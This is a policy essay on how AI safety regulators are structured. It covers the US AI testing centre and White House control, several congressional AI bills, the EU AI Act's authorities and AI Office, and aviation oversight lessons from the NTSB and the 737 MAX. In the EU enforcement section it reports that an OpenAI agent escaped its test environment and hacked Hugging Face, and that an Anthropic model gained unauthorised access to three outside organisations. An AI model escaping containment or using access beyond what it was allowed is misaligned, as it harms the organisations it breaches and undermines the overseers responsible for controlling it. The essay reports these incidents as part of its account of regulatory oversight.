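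The centre's tests also seem to have had little influence on the government's most drastic decision about a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials since April. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. The centre had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, his former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The centre also played a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

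In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. By then Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

Two reports in the autumn described control of the centre shifting to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an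 Associated Press report, citing two former government officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Both stories depend on unnamed sources, and they differ on how formal the arrangement is. If the plan reported in October went ahead, one of the officials' new supervisors helped to stop the centre's publications. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but the halt in publication would make an altered finding much harder to detect.

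### Political control and industry influence

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that the White House would change or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. That fear combines political control, where the president's appointees can steer the testers, with industry influence, where the companies can. The two may coincide, but they also diverged in 2026.

The Fable 5 order went against Anthropic. Officials who control a testing centre can be more lenient or more severe depending on whether they like a company, and Burns's removal suggests that feelings about particular companies affected the centre. The older worry about fairness to the accused therefore applies here too. Bullock points out that the export order gave Anthropic no due process, and that the government had improvised the order from powers Congress had not designed for AI models.

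Industry influence works mostly through expertise and access. The centre's staff in mid-2026 included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Burns would have brought experience from Anthropic. A centre that never hired from AI companies would struggle to find people who can test the most advanced models. The Interior Department had the same difficulty with petroleum engineers.

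OpenAI's plan for the centre is a more direct example. In June 2026 the company proposed that Congress strengthen the centre and require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the plan, as Khan (2026) describes it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the centre could not block a release, and if the centre missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without its results. The centre would also develop some of its most important test methods with the companies it was measuring. These include methods for detecting a loss of human control and for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

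There are no agreed methods yet for measuring either, which is a fair reason to involve the companies. Khan replies that the government could acquire the access and talent to do the work itself, so developing the methods jointly is a choice made for speed. She also warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards can still be influenced by whichever party knows the most about the technology. Her argument is fairly convincing, but the government would need a much larger testing centre to act on it. Anthropic published a different plan eight days after OpenAI's, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. AI companies therefore do not always ask for a weak regulator, although a company that asks for strict tests may expect them to hurt its rivals more.

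Moving the centre further from the White House would reduce political control but do little to limit industry influence. An independent centre would still need companies to hand over their models, and it might need their goodwill even more without the president's support.

Defenders of moving the centre closer to the president argue that this could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The events of June give that argument some support. The centre apparently tested Fable 5 in time, but people with influence over the president decided what happened to the model. Testers who worked in the White House might at least be heard. So far there is no sign that the centre has gained influence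 or money.

There is also a case for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help attackers. The order to stop publishing came as officials grew more concerned about misuse of models such as Mythos. But the centre could leave the dangerous details out of a report and still publish whether a model passed.

Money may limit the centre as much as politics does. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that. Its American figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI receives between $80 million and $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff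 as the centre.

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. This suggests that the American centre found fewer, but it may have found problems that neither it nor the companies made public.

### Plans to give the centre more power

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would take the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and authorise $100 million a year for it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director, who would oversee tests of American and competitors' AI systems.

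The centre would also supervise independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess whether the leading AI companies were managing catastrophic risks adequately. It would write the rules for IVOs and grant and revoke their licences. It could penalise a developer that failed to hire an IVO or refused to hand over records. A developer that hired one and handed over its records might not have to act on the IVO's recommendations, which Bullock considers a serious gap. He nonetheless called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for the most advanced AI, but opposed it as written because it would have overridden too many state laws.

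One advantage of letting the same centre test models and license private testers is that it could compare a tester's conclusions with its own. An office that cannot test models itself would find it hard to tell a careful tester from a careless one. Combining testing with rulemaking is also normal in other industries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets vehicle safety standards.

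The centre could end up judging its own earlier decisions. If its testers found a danger that a licensed assessor had missed, they would also expose a possible mistake by the colleagues who had licensed that assessor, and both groups would answer to the same director. The U.S. Supreme Court worried in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* that a person who has made a critical decision will want to validate it later. Separating the two groups within the centre would deal with much of this problem. Congress could forbid the licensing staff to supervise the testers or edit their reports, and require the centre to publish its results.

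Internal rules would do less to address the problem posed by the centre's job of defending American companies abroad. If the centre kept that job after gaining the power to penalise those companies, it would have a full dual mandate.

A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would leave the centre in NIST. The text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June would establish the centre by statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its budget could rise to $20 million, and the bill calls for a study of whether to move it elsewhere. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still remove another director after four days unless Congress also restricted the grounds for dismissal.

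### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23 with four other members. It would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, most of the powers that the earlier draft proposed for the centre. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would make the rules and license IVOs, with advice from expert panels. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO for continuing assessments. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

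The Secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, could then order the developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding of risk. The developer could demand a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. The US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in would enforce the reporting and assessment duties through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

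The July bill would have separated these functions fairly thoroughly. Private assessors would examine the developers, the Secretary would issue stop orders, the Justice Department and the states would bring penalty cases, and judges would make the final decisions. However, the Secretary would both issue a stop order and defend it at a hearing, presumably within the same department, so the courts would be the developer's only clearly independent check. Even so, Anthropic would have had far more protection than it had in June. The bill also made these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have ruled out using export controls for that purpose.

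However, the Under Secretary would have had a conflict of interest over the private assessors (IVOs). The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding its methods adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified later proved too dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary would therefore have a reason to blame the developer, because blaming the IVO's methods would mean admitting that the original approval was a mistake.

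Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have barred new state rules on several of the same subjects. None of the three was law in early December 2026.

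| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | The centre, and IVOs that it licenses | Penalise developers that do not hire an IVO or that withhold records |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | IVOs that the Under Secretary licenses | Issue temporary stop orders, subject to a hearing and court review |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | IVOs | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
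| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Under MONITOR, private testers would evaluate models and government officials would decide whether to allow their release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as roughly formalising what the Trump administration already does. Because the officials would not have tested the models themselves, they would have less of a stake in defending the results. They would also know less about the models, and the independence of the private testers would matter a great deal.

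The SAFE AI Act would concentrate the most power in the government. Government evaluators would test models against government standards before companies used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The centre could also require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and to maintain meaningful human oversight of their work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The advantage is that the testers would work for the public rather than for a firm the developer had hired. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties, emergency powers and "due process", but does not specify who would hear a company's challenge.

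That omission matters because the Administrative Procedure Act would not necessarily make up for it. Approval of a new model under MONITOR, for example, would probably count as an initial licence, which the Act exempts from its separation rule.

All three proposals would also place the regulator in a department whose primary mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". The Secretary would be responsible for both helping the AI industry grow and stopping its most dangerous products. The Interior Department's leasing and safety bureaus also share a Secretary. Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, and a rule separating his staff would not change his views.

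Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, partly for this reason. Those departments have useful expertise, but at least two have interests of their own. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department (formerly Defense) wants to use their models. An independent commission like the NRC would avoid most of these conflicts, but it would need enough confirmed members to make decisions, which OSHRC has not had since April 2023.

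## The European Union's AI authorities

The bills before Congress would create a regulator for the most powerful AI models, and the European Union already has one. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigate and fine companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act also sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. Its conflict-of-interest rules are strictest for private testing firms and the officials who approve them, and loosest for the Commission.

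### Testing firms and the officials who approve them

The Act's system of oversight is modelled on EU product safety law. A company that sells a high-risk system may need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private testing firm. A notifying authority in each country approves and monitors these bodies. A market surveillance authority inspects systems already on sale or in use and can order them off the market.

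The European Commission's *Article 28* page gives the official rules for notifying authorities, which may not do the work of the firms they approve or offer consultancy commercially. Within an authority, the people who assessed a firm may not decide whether to approve it. This internal separation covers first-time approvals, which the US Administrative Procedure Act exempts from its own separation rule. It is weaker than the American rule in another respect, because Article 28 does not stop assessors from advising the decision-makers privately.

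Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. However, the company normally chooses and pays its notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient. The notified body also both examines the system and decides whether to certify it. US law is similarly less strict about separating these functions when a decision rests solely on tests.

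These rules affect fewer systems than one might expect. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems can require a notified body. These are systems that identify or categorise people by their faces or other physical traits, or that try to recognise emotions. For most other listed uses, such as screening job applicants, the company checks its own compliance. (AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require an outside assessment.)

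Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. It also lets a country have one authority both approve testing firms and inspect products. Like the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, such an authority would be reluctant to find fault with a testing firm it had approved.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in appointing their AI authorities a week before the deadline of August 2, 2025. According to CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC led a joint letter urging the Commission to make sure that these authorities were independent.

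### A border agency buys a biometric system

Suppose a country's border police want cameras in a passport hall that compare travellers' faces with a watch list. The AI Act classes this as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. A gate that only checks whether a traveller matches his own passport would not count as remote biometric identification.

The company selling the system may assess it itself if it has fully applied official EU standards that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise, the system needs an outside assessment before the sale. For most buyers, the company can choose any suitable notified body to carry this out. Under Article 43(1), however, the market surveillance authority must do it if the system is for a police, immigration or asylum authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent office that oversees the EU's own institutions, must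 do it if the system is for an EU agency such as Frontex, which helps guard the EU's external borders.

| Step | Private buyer | National border police | Frontex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the system and issue a certificate | Notified body that the seller chooses | Market surveillance authority | EDPS |
| Inspect it in use | Market surveillance authority | The same authority | EDPS |
| Hear a complaint under the AI Act | Market surveillance authority | The same authority | EDPS |
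| Hear a complaint about personal data | Data protection authority | Data protection authority, possibly the same one again | EDPS |

If the cameras wrongly flagged travellers from one ethnic group far more often than others, and one of those travellers complained, the authority hearing the complaint would have to consider whether its own certificate was a mistake. *Withrow v. Larkin* distinguished this situation from the ordinary combination of investigating and judging. The traveller would also have no right to a ruling under the AI Act, because the authority only has to take complaints into account in its inspection work. The traveller might achieve more through a court case or a data protection complaint.

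The arrangement prevents the worst conflict, police certifying their own surveillance systems, because the market surveillance authority for these systems must be either the country's data protection authority or an equally independent body. The law probably gives this authority the certification work too because police forces would rather not show their watch-list technology to a commercial laboratory. A country could reduce the remaining problem fairly cheaply by assigning certification and inspection to different staff.

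Nobody knows yet how this will work in practice, because the rules for new biometric systems do not apply until December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then generally have until August 2030 to comply.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has supervised data protection in the EU's institutions, now about 80, for two decades. *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026), a speech by the Supervisor to members of the European Parliament, lists four roles the office now has. It inspects the institutions' AI systems, certifies some of the biometric ones, remains their data protection authority, and must itself obey the AI Act as an EU body. Article 74 of the Act exempts only the EU's Court of Justice, when it acts as a court, from EDPS inspection, and it designates no other body to inspect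 the EDPS's own AI.

The Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents from the market surveillance authority. For EU institutions, the EDPS is the market surveillance authority and, as data protection authority, also one of the three bodies entitled to request documents. It may therefore have to request them from itself. Wiewiórowski said the office was considering new rules of procedure to deal with this.

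In October 2024, the EDPS set up an AI unit that is organisationally independent of the data protection staff. The EDPS has made less progress on separating certification from inspection. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) acknowledges that having both roles "poses additional challenges", and promises to separate them "when required". The delay is defensible so far, since certification is not due to begin until the end of 2027. Any separation will be internal, because all the staff answer to the same Supervisor.

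The office's advisory work creates a less obvious conflict. It advises institutions on complying with the Act and has started a pilot "sandbox", a supervised programme in which they can develop and test AI systems with its guidance. A private notified body could not provide such consultancy to a company whose system it was going to certify. If the EDPS advised Frontex on the design of a system, then certified and inspected that system, it would partly be judging its own advice. The office hasn't said that it will keep sandbox staff away from certification.

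The EDPS has been gentle in its enforcement. Before the Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, it asked the institutions to check for prohibited uses, and none reported any. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the institutions were assessing themselves. According to the EDPS (2025), the office can also act on prohibited uses without waiting for a complaint and impose fines of up to €1.5 million.

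The EDPS also inspects the AI that the Commission uses, so the Commission does not supervise its own use of AI. In January 2026, the EDPS and the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, asked lawmakers to confirm this in the binding part of a new law that would expand the Commission's powers. The lawmakers put it only in the preamble, which probably matters little because Article 74 already gives the EDPS the job in binding terms.

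### The AI Office

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission, and the Act's definitions treat any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission created it in 2024, largely by reorganising a directorate that already worked on AI and digital industry.

The Commission also promotes AI. In October 2025 it adopted a strategy to get more European businesses and public services to use the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said the aim was "to spark innovation" and make companies more competitive (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). She also speaks for the Commission on enforcing the AI Act. The AI Office itself has invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of EU-backed innovation centres.

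The office's dual mandate extends to individual jobs. In August 2026 it announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would be its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes his work as covering "innovation and adoption" as well as testing and evaluating models. An adviser who wants Europeans to use more AI has some reason to hope that the models pass, but there is no evidence that the combined role has affected any test.

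The office also helped write the standards it enforces. It facilitated a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission judges whether the code is adequate, and then whether companies have broken the law. If a company followed the code and its model still caused a disaster, the Commission would have a reason to blame the company instead of the code, which is a fairly ordinary conflict of interest for a regulator.

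### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready and that countries were late to appoint authorities and testing firms.

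The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including most AI in regulated products and the administration of justice. They also continue to supervise public bodies and companies that only use someone else's system.

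For these systems, the AI Office can open an investigation, search a company's premises, decide whether the company broke the law and fine it. The company has a right to see the preliminary findings and respond. But the new articles have no equivalent of Article 28's rule that different people must assess and decide, so an official who approves a small testing laboratory is under a stricter separation rule than one who investigates Google.

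The office can also recover the full cost of its supervision from a company, but only if the company has failed to comply. This gives the office a mild financial incentive to find violations, similar to that of the American mayor whose village depended on the fines from his court. The incentive is limited to recovering costs, because fines under the Omnibus go to the general EU budget.

Lawmakers were more careful about certification. The AI Office is responsible for assessing the high-risk systems it supervises that need an outside check before sale, but the Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies. The seller pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can dismiss a body that performs badly. Delegation keeps the office's inspectors from doing the original tests, but if a certified system turned out to be dangerous, they would still have to criticise an assessment made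 on the Commission's behalf.

Under the change, if the company in the border example had built the face-matching system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company while the national authority supervised the police. The national authority would presumably still do the assessment, now on behalf of the Commission.

### The scientific panel

Three articles of the AI Act bring outsiders into the supervision of general-purpose models. Article 68 creates a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so.

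The European Commission appointed 60 experts, most of them academics, to its scientific panel in June 2026, and its *AI Scientific Panel* page includes their declarations of interest. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, while a third of the members can authorise a request for information. The Commission may, but need not, respond to an alert by demanding documents, testing the model or requiring changes.

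An alert from the panel could embarrass a Commission that was ignoring a danger for commercial or political reasons, especially if the alert became public. The panel can therefore help prevent excessive leniency, which courts do little to prevent. However, the Commission chooses the members and decides whether to renew their two-year terms. In early November, the Commission's list of members still included Abate, who by then was also advising the AI Office. One member out of 60 has little influence on a vote, but a panel that is supposed to push the office to act should not include the office's adviser.

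### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It made its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative".

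The office soon had a serious case. During the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that companies needed to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

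Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on October 9. It is unclear how far the Act reaches, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents.

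By early December the Commission had apparently not fined anyone under these powers or ordered a model off the market, but four months is too short to read much into this. The requests show that a body that promotes AI can be willing to investigate the leading companies. However, both companies are American, and the Commission's promotional work is mostly meant to help European ones. An investigation of Mistral, the leading French developer, would be a better test.

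### Should the regulator be independent?

The Commission's basic defence is that promotion and safety support each other. The Act aims both to encourage the use of trustworthy AI and to protect people from harm, and people are more likely to use AI they trust. This is true up to a point, but the US Atomic Energy Commission could have made the same argument about reactors. The two aims conflict when a regulator must decide whether to delay a popular product because of a risk that may never materialise.

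A stronger defence is that companies can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. That protects them from an overzealous Commission much as independent judges protect employers from OSHA. It does less for the public if the Commission is too lenient, because a failure to fine is much harder to challenge than a fine. The Omnibus provides one small remedy by letting a national authority ask the AI Office to act if it suspects a violation by a company that the office supervises. The office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

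The Commission also argues that central supervision is more coherent, because a single regulator can examine a model and the products built on it together when one company makes both. It adds that 27 national authorities would struggle to hire enough people who understand the models.

The best argument for an independent agency concerns trade more than the promotion of AI. The Commission negotiates with the United States on behalf of the EU. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Commissioners deciding whether to fine OpenAI must therefore also worry about tariffs on cars. The head of an independent agency, with a fixed term and no responsibility for trade, could more easily ignore such threats.

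In 2023 the European Parliament voted to make the AI Office an independent body with its own legal personality, although mainly to coordinate national authorities. The final AI Act left it in the Commission. EU law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency, but it does not rule out enforcement powers, since the European Securities and Markets Authority can already fine credit rating agencies. The European Data Protection Supervisor is also independent of the Commission and can fine it.

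Independence would not solve the shortage of staff. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. A new agency formed from the compliance and safety teams would have about 70 people and would need its own lawyers and administrators.

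Many groups that want tougher enforcement have focused on getting the Commission to use its existing powers. In July, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, urging them to impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

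## Aviation: accident investigation, promotion and certification by the manufacturer

The US government has regulated civil aviation for a century and has separated some conflicting functions while deliberately combining others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent board, investigates crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, lost most of its duty to promote aviation in 1996. But the FAA still lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of approving their own company's aircraft. This practice attracted little public attention until two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

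### Who investigates a crash

Congress took almost fifty years to settle who should investigate aviation accidents. In 1926 it gave the task to the Commerce Department, which was also supposed to promote flying. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* traces the later changes. A separate three-member Air Safety Board took over in 1938, but two years later the work went to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and regulated the airlines' business. If a weak rule had contributed to a crash, the board would have had to find fault with its own work. In 1967 the new NTSB took over investigations, but Congress put it inside the Transportation Department, along with the FAA.

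The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. Congress reasoned that an investigator may have to criticise other government agencies, and cannot do so properly unless it is completely separate from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* gives much the same explanation.

In 1972 a cargo door blew open on a DC-10 over Ontario, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA's administrator instead let the manufacturer fix the door voluntarily. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Even if the NTSB had been independent at the time, it could not have overruled the FAA, because the 1974 Act that later made it independent gave it no power to make rules, impose fines or ground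 aircraft.

The NTSB's influence comes mainly from what it publishes. It determines the probable cause of a crash, which can include the FAA's own failures, and the Transportation Department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The FAA can refuse a recommendation, but refusing will look bad if the same kind of accident happens again.

This matters particularly when the FAA is involved in an accident, because it runs air traffic control as well as regulating safety. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. By March the NTSB had reported 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in a little over three years, using data that the FAA could have analysed itself. The NTSB urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever airliners were using certain runways, and the FAA restricted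 the route within days.

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone to adopt them, but the figure is hard to interpret. The NTSB itself judges whether a response is acceptable, the recipients include airlines and state governments as well as the FAA, and an easy change counts as much as an expensive one. Some recommendations that the FAA rejected turned out to be among the most important.

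The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. It has only about 400 employees, so it lets the manufacturer and the airline send specialists to help establish the facts, though it keeps them out of the final analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts would prefer the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities, to reduce the risk of bias. The NTSB is not independent of the president either. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

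The NTSB also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. An administrative law judge hears the case first, and the NTSB's members can then review it. This closely resembles the arrangement in workplace safety. In 2012 Congress removed a requirement that the NTSB accept the FAA's interpretations of FAA rules. The NTSB's two roles can still overlap awkwardly, because its members may have to judge a pilot whose crash they have also investigated.

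### The duty to promote aviation

From its creation in 1958, the FAA had a dual mandate to promote civil aviation and keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, after oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed badly started a fire in the cargo hold. The NTSB blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. In 1988, after an earlier fire, the NTSB had recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishers for holds of this type, but the FAA had decided that the benefit would not justify the cost. A regulator with no duty to promote airlines might have made the same calculation, since every safety regulator has to consider costs, but the decision was embarrassing for an agency with a dual mandate.

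That October, Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's main statutory duties and told the agency to treat safety as its highest priority. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said that they did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions, and that they were mostly responding to public perceptions of a conflict. Federal law still directs the FAA's administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

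There is little evidence that the FAA became less sympathetic to the industry. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 aircraft that were overdue for crack inspections. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes later cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, including one about the 787's lightning protection.

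The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution. But it also quotes a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, carried out by a contractor for the agency in 2020. Many of the staff believed that senior leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". Of those who responded, 49% thought that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report problems. Without a similar survey from before 1996, we cannot tell whether things had improved, but removing promotion from the FAA's list of duties did not make its safety staff confident that safety came first.

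### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

The FAA must certify every aircraft design before a manufacturer can sell the aircraft in the United States. The law allows it to delegate much of this work, which it does through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the process worked roughly as follows:

1. The FAA authorised Boeing to set up a unit of its own employees to act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had less say over who joined the unit than it had under earlier forms of delegation.
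2. For each project, the FAA decided which tasks to delegate. It was supposed to delegate familiar and low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety.
3. Boeing's engineers carried out tests and analyses to show that the design met the FAA's requirements.
4. For delegated tasks, a member of the unit, then called an authorised representative, examined this evidence and decided for the FAA whether the design complied.
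5. The FAA reviewed the unit's work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issued the certificate.

The authorised representatives were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing employed them. The EU's AI Act would not allow this for a notified body.

The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

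### The flight-control software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when that angle was normal.

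The House committee reconstructed what Boeing knew and how little of it reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and finds the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing passed this on, although at least four authorised representatives knew |
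| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agrees | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Boeing does not repeat its analysis of possible failures | Officials agree, within hours of the redesign's approval, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They do not know about the redesign |
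| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorised representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismiss them | The representative does not tell the FAA |

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to such a malfunction within four seconds. Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign in 2016, later told the committee that he had not known about the test pilot's slow reaction. He said he also had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

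The FAA also made mistakes. According to Insurance Journal, it first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* adds that Boeing gave the FAA its formal risk assessment only a few months before certification. FAA managers said this timing was not unusual, which suggests that the FAA often had to decide what to delegate before seeing the manufacturer's full risk assessment.

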